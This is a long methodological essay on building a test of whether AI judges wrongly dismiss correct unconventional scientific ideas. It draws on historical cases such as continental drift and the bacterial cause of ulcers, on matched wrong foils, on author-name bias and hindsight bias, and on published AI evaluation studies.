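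People who doubted that bacteria cause ulcers also had evidence. The physician Kimball Atwood points out at Science-Based Medicine that drugs that reduce stomach acid healed more than 90 percent of ulcers, compared with about 30 percent for a placebo. The ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the drugs and healed again when they resumed. Marshall and Warren had found the bacteria in all 13 of their patients with duodenal ulcers, but bacteria might thrive where an ulcer already exists. The two researchers acknowledged in *The Lancet* in 1984 that a study like theirs could not prove cause and effect.

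Treatment trials provided better evidence. Marshall, Warren and colleagues treated 100 ulcer patients and reported in 1988 that ulcers returned within a year in 84 percent of those who still had the bacteria and 21 percent of those who did not. Some patients had taken bismuth, with or without an antibiotic, and critics suspected that it might be healing the ulcers by some means other than killing the bacteria. An Austrian team left out the bismuth in a 1993 trial, and ulcers returned in 85 percent of patients who took only an acid-reducing drug and 2 percent of those who also took antibiotics. In February 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection.

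A historical timeline from the CDC, the US public health agency, describes the medical community as slow to accept the findings, and eleven years passed between Marshall's submission and the panel. But the earliest trial results that Thagard cites appeared in 1987, seven years before the panel, and seven years seems fairly quick for overturning an established and effective treatment. The claim that bacteria live in the stomach fails the entry rule because specialists accepted it too readily. The claim that they cause ulcers could enter with an as-of date of 1984, but only if the compiler adds published criticism from those years to the one rejected report.

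John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, faced real rejection for his claim that an infection causes ulcers. Atwood recounts that he reached this conclusion in 1958 and treated patients with a mixture of antibiotics. An American medical journal turned down his paper in 1966, the Greek authorities repeatedly refused to approve his pill, and a disciplinary committee fined him. In 1967 he proposed a trial in which 50 patients would receive his treatment and 50 the usual one. Lykoudis, who died in 1980, wrote that he could understand the refusal to approve his pill but not the refusal to test it.

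According to Atwood, Lykoudis was hard to distinguish from a quack at the time. He relied on patients' testimony, claimed almost perfect results in 30,000 cases and never identified the bacterium. His case may make a better test item than Marshall's, because the judge has to find the good idea in a poor argument. But no copy of the rejected paper survives, so whoever compiles the test would have to work from the booklet he published himself. Nobody ever tested his pill either, so the item has to use the general claim that an infection causes ulcers.

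### Premature discoveries

A judge might dismiss a true idea because nobody yet knows what to do with it. In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular biologist Stent called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps can connect its implications to generally accepted knowledge. His main example was Oswald Avery's 1944 finding that genes are made of DNA. Chemists then believed that DNA repeats the same four units in a fixed order, so it could not carry information. Geneticists knew about Avery's result but could not build on it. At a 1950 symposium celebrating fifty years of genetics, only one of twenty essayists gave it more than a passing mention.

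By 1952, Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of DNA's four units differ between species, so their order might carry genetic information after all. When Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase reported that year that a virus infects bacteria mainly by injecting DNA, geneticists accepted the conclusion almost at once.

Compilers should check even this example. Stent himself quotes a microbiologist who remembered excitement when Avery's paper came out. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg also disputed Stent's account in *Reply to Gunther Stent on Alleged 'Prematurity' of the Work of Avery*, which *Scientific American* did not publish. Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, another of Stent's examples, may also fail the entry rule. Hardly anyone seems to have mentioned it for 35 years, so there may be no record of a competent person considering it and setting it aside.

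Michael Polanyi's case fits the rule better. Between 1914 and 1916 he published a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, with strong experimental support. Physicists had just discovered how much electrical forces explain about matter. Polanyi's theory seemed incompatible with those forces, so the leading authorities thought it ridiculous. In the 1930s a new theory of the forces between molecules removed the conflict. Polanyi nevertheless defended the people who had rejected his theory. He argued that science needs a strong presumption against evidence that contradicts the accepted view. Scientists must sometimes disregard such evidence even when they cannot explain it, he thought, in the hope that it will prove false or irrelevant.

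Stent also applied the idea to his own time. Some psychologists had reported that injecting an extract from trained animals into untrained ones transferred a memory. Few brain scientists tried to check this, and Stent thought they were right not to, because even a true result would not have connected with anything they knew. He called the theory premature "whether true or false". Hook writes in *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a later volume of responses to Stent, that Stent considered it appropriate to ignore premature claims so that false leads would not overwhelm science.

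### Scoring against the truth or against the evidence

If Stent is right, a judge can dismiss a true idea and still be judging well. Suppose a judge rejects Polanyi's theory as it stood in 1916. The theory was correct, so this is a false rejection, but the judge has followed the policy Polanyi himself recommended. The tester has to decide whether to score verdicts by whether the idea proved correct or by what the evidence supported at the time.

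Scoring against the outcome is more objective, because the compiler has already recorded it, but this rewards lucky guesses and punishes reasonable caution. Scoring against the evidence is fairer to the judge, but someone has to decide what the evidence supported, and that person may be an expert with today's prejudices. Historians still disagree about continental drift after decades of study. *American Intransigence* (2007), for example, disputes the view of many historians that the papers at a 1926 symposium in New York were strong enough to justify rejecting every form of drift.

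The tester can record both the idea's outcome, which comes from the file, and the strength of the evidence. To measure that strength, several people who do not know how the idea fared can read the finished item and rate how well it supports the claim. If their ratings differ widely, the tester should not call any answer to that item unreasonable.

A better response scale also removes much of the conflict. A judge who can only accept or reject has to treat "unproven" and "worthless" as the same answer. The judge could instead choose from "established", "not established but worth pursuing", "not worth pursuing" and "I cannot follow the argument". The cases above might then look like this:

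| Claim | As-of date | Outcome | Most defensible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The continents have moved relative to one another | 1924 | right | worth pursuing |
| The continents have moved relative to one another | 1968 | right | established |
| Tidal and rotational forces move the continents | 1924 | wrong | not worth pursuing |
| An infection causes ulcers (Lykoudis) | 1967 | right for most ulcers | worth pursuing |
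| Bacteria cause most ulcers (Marshall and Warren) | 1984 | right | worth pursuing |
| Bacteria cause most ulcers | 1994 | right | established |

On this scale, a judge falsely rejects continental drift in 1924 only by rating it "not worth pursuing." The tester should say what resources pursuing the idea would take, because a trial with 100 patients is much easier to justify than ten years of a laboratory's work. Unless the tester states these resources or limits how many ideas the judge may choose, a timid judge could call every idea worth pursuing and never falsely reject one. Polanyi and Stent would probably still object that even a small trial is too much when there are thousands of strange claims to try. That objection is reasonable, but including wrong ideas in the test partly answers it by showing how many false leads a generous judge would follow.

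### Ideas that nobody revived

Rejected ideas are later accepted only if somebody revives them. Harry Hess and the navy's surveys of the sea floor, for example, helped revive continental drift. Correct ideas that nobody revived are still recorded as errors or not recorded at all, so no compiler can collect them. They may have had weaker evidence or less persistent authors than the revived ideas. If so, an evaluator who does well on the revived ideas could still dismiss many of the others.

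Large data sets have the same problem. *ReviewGuard* started with 10,253 rejected AI papers but could match only 2,365 to a later publication. Huang matched about 77 percent of submissions to the ICLR conference with a citation database, and the missing ones were mostly rejected papers whose authors never posted them online again. Even a good paper is therefore likely to be missing if its author gave up after one bad review.

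To avoid selecting ideas for their fame, researchers can start with a current textbook, trace each settled finding to its first publication, and keep those with a documented rejection. This method finds obscure cases, which judges are less likely to recognise, and shows how many accepted findings met no resistance. It misses ideas that never reached a textbook.

### The unfair human baseline

Comparing an AI judge with the experts who originally rejected the ideas is unfair to the experts. The compiler chose the ideas because those experts rejected them, so the experts are wrong on every item, and even an AI that guessed at random would appear to beat them easily.

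The experts who rejected these ideas did not necessarily have poor judgement. Suppose competent reviewers each have a 30 percent chance of rejecting any good paper, purely by luck, and a compiler gathers 20 good papers that such reviewers rejected. The original reviewers were wrong about all 20, but equally skilled reviewers reading the same papers today would reject only about six. The difference arises because the compiler chose only papers that had been rejected.

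This affects published comparisons too. *ReviewGuard* compares its model with human reviewers on papers that conferences rejected after those same reviews, which puts the humans at a disadvantage. Huang defines one group of papers partly by their weak or disputed review scores, so the conference's 83.7 percent rejection rate for that group is unsurprising.

A fair comparison needs newly recruited people who read the same items as the AI, in the same wording and with the same response scale, and who do not know how the ideas fared. Because these people will have modern training, their verdicts cannot show how geologists thought in 1924, but they can show whether the AI dismisses more of these ideas than competent people do.

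### Citations instead of correctness

Documenting ideas one at a time is slow, and the person compiling them may spend days on a case like Lykoudis and then discard it. Using citation counts is much faster, since a researcher can label thousands of rejected papers as successes without anyone reading them.

Papers labeled "high-impact" may have had little impact. *ReviewGuard* uses the 1,000 most cited of its rejected and later published papers as its high-impact set. The top hundred average 214 citations, but the bottom hundred average 5.8. A paper with six citations may be good, but six citations do not show that reviewers missed something important, let alone that the paper's claims are true.

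Even a very high citation count reflects how much a paper is used more than whether it is true. Many AI papers introduce a method or data set, and researchers cite them because the method or data set is convenient. Researchers also cite papers to say that they are wrong. Work by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan suggests that early counts can also miss good novel papers.

The published paper may also differ from the one that reviewers rejected. *ReviewGuard* matches submissions to publications by the similarity of their titles and abstracts, so the two can still match after an author has fixed a serious error. The reviewers would then have been right to reject the first version, but the later citations would make their decision look like a mistake. A tester who uses such papers should at least show the judge the version that the reviewers saw.

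Citation sets can still help answer questions that need large samples, such as whether a judge scores papers lower when they combine unusual topics. The tester should report those results separately from those on documented ideas, because in a pooled result a few thousand citation labels will outweigh a few dozen ideas known to be correct.

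## Choosing wrong ideas to set beside them

The test needs wrong ideas as well as correct ones because a judge might accept everything, and some AI models nearly do. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models whether proposals for machine-learning research were methodologically sound. LLaMA-3.3-70B approved 99.4 percent of the proposals that human reviewers had rated sound, the highest rate of the twelve, so it would have looked like the best judge if the test had included only those. But it also approved 98 percent of the proposals that reviewers had rated unsound.

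Each wrong idea needs the same kind of file as an idea that was later accepted, but its file must end with good grounds for thinking the claim false, such as a measurement that contradicts it. It isn't enough that nobody believes the idea today, because some correct ideas may never have been revived.

### What a foil should share with its partner

Each vindicated idea gets a foil as its partner. The two should be alike in anything that could help a judge guess the answer without weighing the argument:

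| What to match | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Field | The judge does better on the side whose subject the judge knows |
| Period | Older ideas sound wrong because their assumptions have dated |
| Strangeness to contemporaries | If the foils are stranger, a judge who dismisses anything odd looks discerning |
| Quality of argument | The judge rewards the more skilful author |
| Amount of evidence | The judge counts observations without asking what they show |
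| Length | The judge favours the longer text |

Superficial cues can help a judge tell sound proposals from unsound ones. Ho and colleagues tested a rule that accepted or rejected their proposals by length alone. It accepted 63.3 percent of the sound proposals and rejected 58.5 percent of the unsound ones, an average of about 61 percent correct. The twelve AI models averaged about 59 percent by the same measure. The researchers set the rule's cut-off using the same proposals, which gave it some advantage, but a judge that responded only to length could still have matched the models.

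If the tester matches the two texts so closely that they are equally convincing in every way, even an excellent judge can do no better than chance. The tester should therefore match how much evidence each idea has and how well its author presents it, but leave the foil at least one weakness that a careful reader could have found by the as-of date. The people who rate the strength of each item's evidence without knowing its outcome can check this. Their ratings of the two items should be close, and some of them should notice the weakness.

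### Continental drift and the expanding Earth

The debate that continental drift eventually won also provides a good wrong idea to compare it with. Kragh (2015) recounts in *Expanding Earth and declining gravity* that between about 1955 and 1970, some geologists defended a third theory besides drift and a static Earth. They thought that continental rock had once covered all of a smaller Earth, and that as the Earth expanded, this crust split and oceans formed in the cracks.

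An expanding Earth would explain why distant coastlines fit together and why continents on either side of an ocean share fossils, evidence that Wegener had used to argue for drift. Like drift, expansion lacked an agreed cause. The Hungarian geophysicist László Egyed suggested that dense matter in the Earth's core was slowly turning into a lighter form. Others relied on the physicist Paul Dirac's proposal that gravity weakens as the universe ages. Some able people took expansion seriously, including Arthur Holmes, who had earlier proposed the currents that might move continents.

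*The Earth expansion theory and its transition from scientific hypothesis* (Sudiro, 2014) describes continental drift as more heterodox than Earth expansion, because scientists already accepted that planets could change size, though most expected them to shrink. Expansion also didn't require a force to push continents sideways. A judge in 1960 who preferred the less outlandish idea might well have chosen expansion, which was wrong.

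The claims need careful wording, because supporters of the expanding Earth theory also believed that the continents had moved apart. If both items contained only that claim, both would be right. The drift item could instead be that the continents have moved across an Earth of constant size. The wrong item could be the Australian geologist Warren Carey's 1958 claim that the Earth was once less than half its present diameter.

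Carey's fast Earth expansion is a safer choice of wrong idea than slow expansion, in which the radius grows by about half a millimetre a year. *Indications from space geodesy, gravimetry and seismology for slow Earth expansion* (2016) still defended the slow version, so that version would be a poor choice for an idea the answer key marks as wrong.

The evidence against fast expansion is much stronger. Kragh notes that 1978 measurements of ancient magnetism in rocks put any growth in the Earth's radius at no more than 0.8 percent over 400 million years. Wu, Collilieux and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy of the International Terrestrial Reference Frame origin and Earth expansion*, later measured the present rate, which EarthSky (2011) gives as 0.1 millimetres a year, too little to distinguish from no change. These findings should go in the foil's file but be left out of the item.

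A careful reader in 1960 could still have found a weakness in the idea that the Earth had expanded. At half its present diameter, the Earth would have had an eighth of its present volume, so with the same mass its average density would have been about 44 grams per cubic centimetre, more than twice that of gold. Otherwise, the Earth must have gained an enormous amount of matter. Drift had no comparable problem, and studies of magnetism in rocks had begun to support it. A judge might fairly call both ideas worth pursuing, so the tester could also ask how probable each one is, to see whether the judge distinguishes between them.

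Continental drift is too famous to be an ideal test item, but a compiler can look for less famous pairs in the same way. For each idea that was later accepted, the compiler can search the same dispute for unconventional rivals that turned out to be wrong.

### Famous scientific errors

Many well-known mistakes are poor matches for ideas that were first rejected, because scientists initially welcomed the mistakes. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and many other scientists soon said they had observed it too. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and secretly removed a prism that the experiment needed, but Blondlot went on reporting the rays. In the 1960s Soviet chemists described polywater, supposedly a syrupy form of water. Western laboratories repeated the result before chemists traced it to impurities.

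If the wrong ideas in the test were all ones that contemporaries accepted, an evaluator could get nearly every item right by going against the opinion of the day, because the correct ideas were all rejected at first.

Water memory fits better, because many scientists disbelieved it at once. In 1988 Jacques Benveniste's team reported in *Nature* that a solution of antibodies still had an effect after being diluted until no antibodies should have remained. The effect disappeared when investigators sent by the journal had the team repeat the experiment without knowing which tubes were which. But as with N-rays and polywater, the mistake was in the observations. A judge who reads only a summary cannot inspect the laboratory, and might reasonably say that the claim was worth checking.

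### Planting a flaw in a sound argument

A tester can also make a foil by damaging a sound argument. The two versions then have the same field, period and style, and nearly the same length. In the pear item, the tester could keep the investigator's conclusion but change one observation, so that trees on the wet valley floor die three times as often as trees on dry slopes. The deaths would then fit the accepted explanation of wet roots, which would make her argument much weaker.

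Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) automated this process in *FLAWS* to produce 713 altered machine-learning papers. An AI model listed each paper's main claims and rewrote passages to introduce an error that undermined one of them. The researchers then discarded errors that the same model judged too easy or found when it reread the paper. Only about 5 percent of the errors written by GPT-5 reached the final stage. In a sample of 118 errors from GPT-5 and a second model, human checkers judged 110 valid.

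GPT-5 was the best of the five models tested, all from 2025. It ranked the planted error among its top ten suspected errors in 39.1 percent of papers, and first in 9 percent. These figures are low partly because the filter kept errors that a strong model had missed. The main results cover only altered papers, so they do not show how often a model would flag sound work. But GPT-5 typically listed nine suspect passages per paper, which suggests many false alarms.

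*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) also includes correct solutions. Its five data sets cover subjects including medicine, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. For 191 difficult science questions, experts reviewed AI-written arguments for a wrong answer and usually revised them, trying to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert. In the medical set, the errors occurred naturally in an AI model's answers, and clinicians described them.

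Models that were about equally good at saying whether a solution was flawed differed more in whether they could identify the flaw. On the science questions, GPT-4o judged whether solutions were flawed about as well as stronger models did, but it was worse at identifying the flaws. A tester should therefore check the judge's reasons, because a judge can reject a wrong idea by luck, citing a fault the idea doesn't have.

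A damaged argument can still have a true conclusion. In one of Recchia and colleagues' sets, 4 of the 95 damaged solutions still reached the right answer, and mites could still be killing the pear trees after the tester has put a flaw in the argument that they are. Accepting a damaged argument is a mistake only if the tester asked whether the argument works, so the tester needs to ask that about these items, which is a different question from the one for the historical items.

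### Proposals that reviewers marked unsound

Real proposals contain flaws that nobody inserted on purpose. Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 submissions to the ICLR conference and kept 1,099 whose reviewers largely agreed on their soundness, rating 641 high and 458 low. An AI model extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results.

On average, the twelve models approved 92 percent of the sound proposals and 74 percent of the unsound ones. When they were instructed to reject anything not clearly strong, approval fell to 36 percent for sound proposals and 20 percent for unsound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal under these instructions.

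Ho and colleagues also compared natural flaws with planted ones. Under the ordinary instructions, GPT-5.4 approved 77 of 100 sound proposals. It approved only one after the researchers replaced the proposals' data sets and measures of success with ones from an unrelated field, but it approved about 35 percent of the proposals that reviewers had found unsound. Crude planted flaws can therefore make a judge look much more careful than it is.

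The reviewers' ratings are imperfect because the reviewers had read the full papers, including the results. Twelve researchers therefore judged 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. By calculation from the published percentages, the researchers agreed with the reviewers on 191 of the 208 proposals rated unsound, but disagreed on 50 of the 119 rated sound. The low ratings seem more dependable than the high ones, although some of the agreement on unsound proposals is due to the researchers' strictness.

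An unsound proposal can also contain a correct idea. If the pear investigator planned to treat every tree for mites, leaving none for comparison, reviewers should mark her trial unsound even if mites are the cause. Such proposals can test whether a judge notices bad methods, but they cannot replace foils whose claims are false.

In a much smaller, informal trial, a user of the online forum LessWrong tested a prompt on three posts that the forum's moderators had rejected. The prompt comes from *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), which offers it to people who want a fresh chatbot to assess their supposed discovery. The chatbots gave two of the posts low marks for scientific validity and the third higher marks, which the user thought reasonable. But the prompt warns that some people have fooled themselves, and the trial included no good posts, so a chatbot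 that disparaged everything would have done about as well.

### Adding conventional ideas

The baseline of familiar ideas, which separates resistance to novelty from general strictness, should include wrong ideas as well as right ones. Together with the vindicated ideas and the foils, that makes four groups, and twentieth-century geology supplies examples of each:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
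| **Conventional** | Mountains float on denser material | Narrow land bridges once joined the continents |
| **Unconventional** | The continents have moved | The Earth has more than doubled in diameter |

Suppose a judge accepts these shares of the ideas in each group (the numbers are invented):

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Conventional** | 90% | 40% |
| **Unconventional** | 60% | 20% |
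| **Loss for unconventional ideas** | 30 points | 20 points |

This judge accepts unconventional ideas less often, whether they are right or wrong, as you would expect from someone who demands a stronger case for them. The judge still accepts right ones three times as often as wrong ones, so it is not dismissing them blindly.

The gap between right and wrong ideas also shrinks, from 50 percentage points to 40. The judge may be worse at assessing unfamiliar arguments, but differences in percentage points measure this only roughly, because shares near 0% or 100% can't fall or rise much further.

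The extra strictness makes the judge reject 30 more of every 100 right ideas and 20 more of every 100 wrong ones. It could still be worthwhile if wrong unconventional ideas far outnumber right ones in practice.

The unconventional ideas may also have had less evidence behind them, so the numbers do not prove that unfamiliarity caused the loss. The experiment with orthodox and homeopathic remedies largely avoided this problem by changing only the remedy. A tester cannot do that with historical ideas, but can compare items whose evidence received similar ratings. If the loss remains among those items, unfamiliarity becomes a more likely explanation.

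An idea that seemed strange to its contemporaries may seem ordinary to the judge. Someone educated today may find land bridges odd and moving continents obvious. The tester can ask present-day readers how strange each idea sounds and re-sort the items by their answers. If the loss appears only in this second sorting, the judge is reacting to what sounds strange now, and the same reaction would lead it to resist new work.

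## Rewriting the ideas without names, dates or hindsight

The compiler's files contain old papers and reviews, so someone has to turn each file into a short item before a judge can use it. The writer may leave in a detail that influences the judge for the wrong reason, such as a famous name, or add something that only a person who knew the outcome would write.

### What a name does to a verdict

Anyone who has heard of continental drift will know the answer on seeing the name "Wegener". But a name can also change an evaluator's verdict without revealing whether the idea was later accepted. In 1982 the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci reported a test of this. They took 12 articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments, each from a different leading journal and published 18 to 32 months earlier. They replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented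 ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential, and sent each article back to the journal that had published it.

Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed, which left nine articles under review. The journals rejected eight of them. Sixteen of the 18 referees advised against publication, often because of "serious methodological flaws".

Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any articles under the original names, so it is hard to tell how much the names mattered. These journals rejected about 80 percent of submissions. At that rate, they would reject at least eight of nine ordinary submissions about 44 percent of the time. Articles that had already passed review should do better, but in the NeurIPS experiment a second committee often disagreed with the first. Even if each article had a one in three chance of being accepted again, the journals would still reject at least eight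 of the nine about 14 percent of the time.

The economist Blattman adds in *Science fails us again* that 18 is a small sample and that the typical psychology paper may well have flawed methods, in which case the second set of referees was right. The invented institution's name wasn't neutral either, since "Center for Human Potential" may sound more like a self-help business than an obscure university.

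A later experiment had a proper comparison and many more reviewers. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, used a new finance paper that two of them had written together. Vernon Smith had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, whereas Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same university. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. In the main comparison the invitation named no author, and the manuscript named Smith, Inoua or nobody:

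| Author shown | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |
| Nobody | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the information was new and that the data supported the conclusions, although every reviewer had the same data. Unlike in the homeopathy experiment, the specific ratings were consistent with the verdict, so a tester who compared them would not have noticed the name's effect.

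The experiment used only one paper and an extreme contrast between authors, so the gap would probably be smaller for two authors of more ordinary standing. But a historical test could easily contain contrasts this large, because the people who turned out to be right often became famous.

AI reviewers also respond to names. In *Prestige over merit* (2026), Howell, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, on ten papers from a leading general science journal. They attached 40 invented author names and four real universities to the papers, and repeated each combination 50 times. When the author came from a little-known university instead of Harvard or Stanford, the model scored the paper's quality about 1 percent lower as editor and 0.6 percent lower as reviewer. As reviewer, it also recommended rejection half a percentage point more often, a difference that was barely statistically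 significant.

These effects are much smaller than those in the finance experiment, but the two studies aren't comparable. The ten papers were all good enough to have been published, so few verdicts were close, and Howell and colleagues expect a larger penalty for weaker work. They also describe two other audits. In one, AI models rated more than 1,000 economics papers, and rated the same papers higher when they carried the names of prominent men or elite institutions. In the other, nine models reviewing machine-learning papers consistently favoured highly ranked institutions. GPT-4o-mini is much weaker than current models, so their bias may differ in size.

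The items should have no author at all, not even an invented, ordinary name, because GPT-4o-mini recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often when a paper had any named author than when it had none. Deleting the name may not be enough, since the model could identify who wrote six of the ten papers until the researchers changed the titles and abstracts.

### Hindsight bias

Names are easy to find and delete, but the writer's knowledge of the outcome is harder to keep out because of *hindsight bias*, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overestimate how foreseeable it was.

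In the classic experiments, reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage included points in favor of each side. For example, the Gurkhas were brave and their raiding tactics suited the mountains, but there were only about 12,000 of them. Some students read only this passage. Others also read a sentence stating the outcome, which was false for most of them. All the students then estimated how probable each of four outcomes had been, given the information in the passage.

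In one group of students, those who had read no result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 percent. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory was 21 percent among students who had read no result and 38 percent among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases, for 24 comparisons in all. In every comparison, the outcome seemed more probable to people who had read that it happened than to those who had read no result, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

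Students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they considered relevant. One sentence in the passage said that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. This may be the more worrying finding for a test, because the person compiling it decides which facts go into each item.

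Some of the shift could be reasonable, since learning that the Gurkhas won is evidence that they were stronger than they looked. So in a second experiment Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the result. They still rated the reported outcomes 9.2 points more likely than students who really did not know. This time nearly all of the effect came from the three events other than the war. In a third experiment 94 students guessed how students who had not been given a result had answered, and overestimated by 8.7 points. A compiler faces much the same task when trying to present the evidence as it looked to people who did not know the outcome.

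In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found the same bias in judgements about scientific experiments. As Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) describe in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, participants read how some experiments worked. Some then read the results, while others considered the same results as possibilities. Those who knew the results found them less surprising and thought they were more likely to recur if the experiment was repeated. When Slovic and Fischhoff asked these people to explain how the opposite could have happened, the bias shrank but did not disappear.

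Most attempts to repeat these studies have found the bias. FORRT, an organisation that keeps a database of replications, lists a successful repeat of the 1977 study, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, with 608 participants. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations, which would put about 66 percent of the people who knew a result above the average of those who did not. For the 1975 study, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, FORRT lists a success with 890 participants and a larger effect of 0.60, but also failures in 2024 and 2025.

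Munnich and colleagues found little hindsight bias in two experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 students. But they had asked every participant to explain an alternative result before giving ratings, and they suspect this removed the bias.

Hindsight bias does not appear every time, but a tester should probably still expect it. The students had learned the outcome minutes before, whereas someone compiling the test ideas has known for years that continents move.

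### How the outcome gets into the text

Hindsight bias can spread from a writer to a reader. *I knew it all along*, a dissertation with four studies, found that more biased authors wrote more distorted articles, and that reading a distorted article could increase the reader's own bias. A judge who has never heard of an idea could therefore tell from the wording that it was later accepted.

A rewrite can favor the winning idea even if every sentence in it is true. The compiler learned that idea in its modern form, and so states it more clearly than its author did. The compiler also leaves out the author's errors, because they look irrelevant now, but keeps the foil's errors, because they seem to be the reason for including the foil. The historian R. H. Tawney, whom Fischhoff quotes, complained that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which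 have triumphed".

Continental drift and the expanding Earth both lacked an accepted cause. Someone compiling the test might still write that Wegener "had not yet found" the force that moves continents, and that Carey "failed to explain" why the Earth should grow. An attentive reader could tell from this wording which of them was right. A judge who picked up such hints would accept more of the vindicated ideas, and fewer of the ones that stayed rejected, than the arguments alone would justify, and so might appear more open to new ideas than it is.

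Telling the compiler to be careful will not help much. *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information* reports that neither urging people to take care nor explaining hindsight bias to them had an appreciable effect. Fischhoff's later essay *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* recommends arguing that events could have gone the other way and returning to records made at the time. It also mentions the biographer Douglas Freeman, who tried not to learn about later events while writing about each period of Robert E. Lee's life. Fischhoff admires this approach but points out that it would require a biographer who did not know that Lee surrendered at Appomattox. A tester can more easily solve this problem, at least for obscure ideas, by giving the writing to somebody who doesn't know how they fared.

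### A procedure for rewriting

The work needs at least three people:

1. The compiler fixes the as-of date for each idea before taking any notes.
2. The compiler lists the idea's claims and evidence, using only texts from before that date and recording the page for each entry.
3. The compiler keeps the author's mistakes in the list, including wrong causes and bad measurements.
4. A writer who does not know how either idea fared turns the lists for a vindicated idea and its foil into two items. Both follow one template, with the same headings and the same word limits.
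5. Another person adds the objections to both items, working from reviews and replies of the time and putting each objection as strongly as the critics did.

The second step needs a rule for what to include, because a compiler who picks the evidence that seems important will pick what later turned out to be important. One simple rule is to include every argument that the author repeats in a summary or conclusion. The compiler should also remove terms that came into use after the item's date. For example, an item set in 1924 cannot mention tectonic plates or sea-floor spreading.

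Rewrites of the vindicated ideas should keep their mistakes, because the original experts had to look past them and a judge of new research will have to do the same. A judge could still reject a whole idea over one bad calculation, so the question at the end of the item should make clear which claim the judge is assessing.

For famous ideas, every available writer may already know the outcome. The writer can then start by spending half a page arguing that the foil could have won, as Fischhoff advises in his essay. This is a weaker safeguard, because the same exercise reduced the bias in the 1977 study but did not eliminate it. For obscure ideas, the compiler should ask the writer afterwards whether they think the idea or the foil was right, and why. A confident correct guess may mean that the compiler's notes already contained the bias.

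The template also keeps the two items equally clear, since it isn't obvious which way a difference in clarity would push the judge. *Barriers to Scientific Contributions* (Armstrong, 1982), a commentary on Peters and Ceci's experiment, offered a wry "author's formula" for getting published, based on a review of research about journals. The formula is to avoid important problems, surprising results and challenges to existing beliefs, and not to write clearly. If Armstrong was right, making an argument clearer could hurt its chances.

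Critics may have left many objections to one idea and few to the other. The person adding the objections should give both ideas the same space, but should not invent objections or weaken real ones to make the two ideas look evenly matched. If one idea faced a much stronger objection at the time, the judge needs to see that.

Rewriting every idea in the same style can hide how it was originally argued. A plain summary of Robert Lucas's rejected paper, for example, would remove the mathematics that its reviewers disliked. The rewritten items therefore test resistance to unfamiliar claims much better than resistance to unfamiliar ways of arguing. To test the latter as well, a tester could keep the original form in a few items and report those results separately.

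### Checking whether the wording gives away the answer

The tester can check the finished items by replacing their subject matter with letters and asking new readers to guess which idea in each pair was later accepted. A sentence might then read "The author noticed that A and B share the same C". The readers can still see the text's length, verbs, hedges and tone. If they guess right more often than chance, the wording contains a hint.

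An AI model or a fixed rule such as "the longer item won" can make the same guesses. Length was a useful clue in Ho and colleagues' proposals. The tester should choose such rules before looking at the items, because with only a few dozen texts it is easy to find a rule that fits by chance.

Readers should not make these guesses from the full text. Someone who picks the right idea after reading the arguments may have done so by judging the arguments well, which is what the test is supposed to reward.

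With 20 pairs, a reader who guesses blindly will get 10 right on average, and 15 or more only about 2 percent of the time. A score of 5 or lower is just as suspicious, because it suggests that whoever rewrote the ideas tried too hard to be fair and made the losing ideas sound better than the winning ones.

This check can easily miss a small leak. A reader who can pick the winner 60 percent of the time will get at least 15 out of 20 right only about once in eight attempts. Adding readers will not fully make up for having so few pairs, but it can show which pairs give away the answer. If nine out of ten readers pick the right item in a pair, the tester can ask them what gave it away, have both items rewritten, and try them on readers who have not seen the earlier version.

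### Continental drift, rewritten twice

In paraphrase, part of Wegener's argument as it stood in 1924 goes roughly like this:

> Two continents on opposite sides of an ocean have coasts that fit together, matching rocks and similar fossils. Geologists explain the fossils by proposing that a stretch of land once joined the continents and later sank. But land floats on denser material, so it cannot sink. The continents must once have been joined and have since moved apart. The tides and a force that pushes land away from the poles have moved them.

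A writer who knows the outcome might produce this:

> An outsider noticed what the experts had overlooked. Two continents fit together like pieces of a puzzle, and the same rocks and fossils continue from one to the other. Geologists clung to the idea of a sunken land bridge, although this contradicted the laws of physics. The outsider realised that the continents had moved apart. No one yet knew what force had moved them. Was the idea worth pursuing?

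There are no names or dates in this version, but hardly anyone would answer no:

| In the bad rewrite | Why it gives the answer away |
|---|---|
| "noticed", "realised" | People can only notice or realise things that are true |
| "overlooked", "clung to" | The writer has already decided that the experts were wrong |
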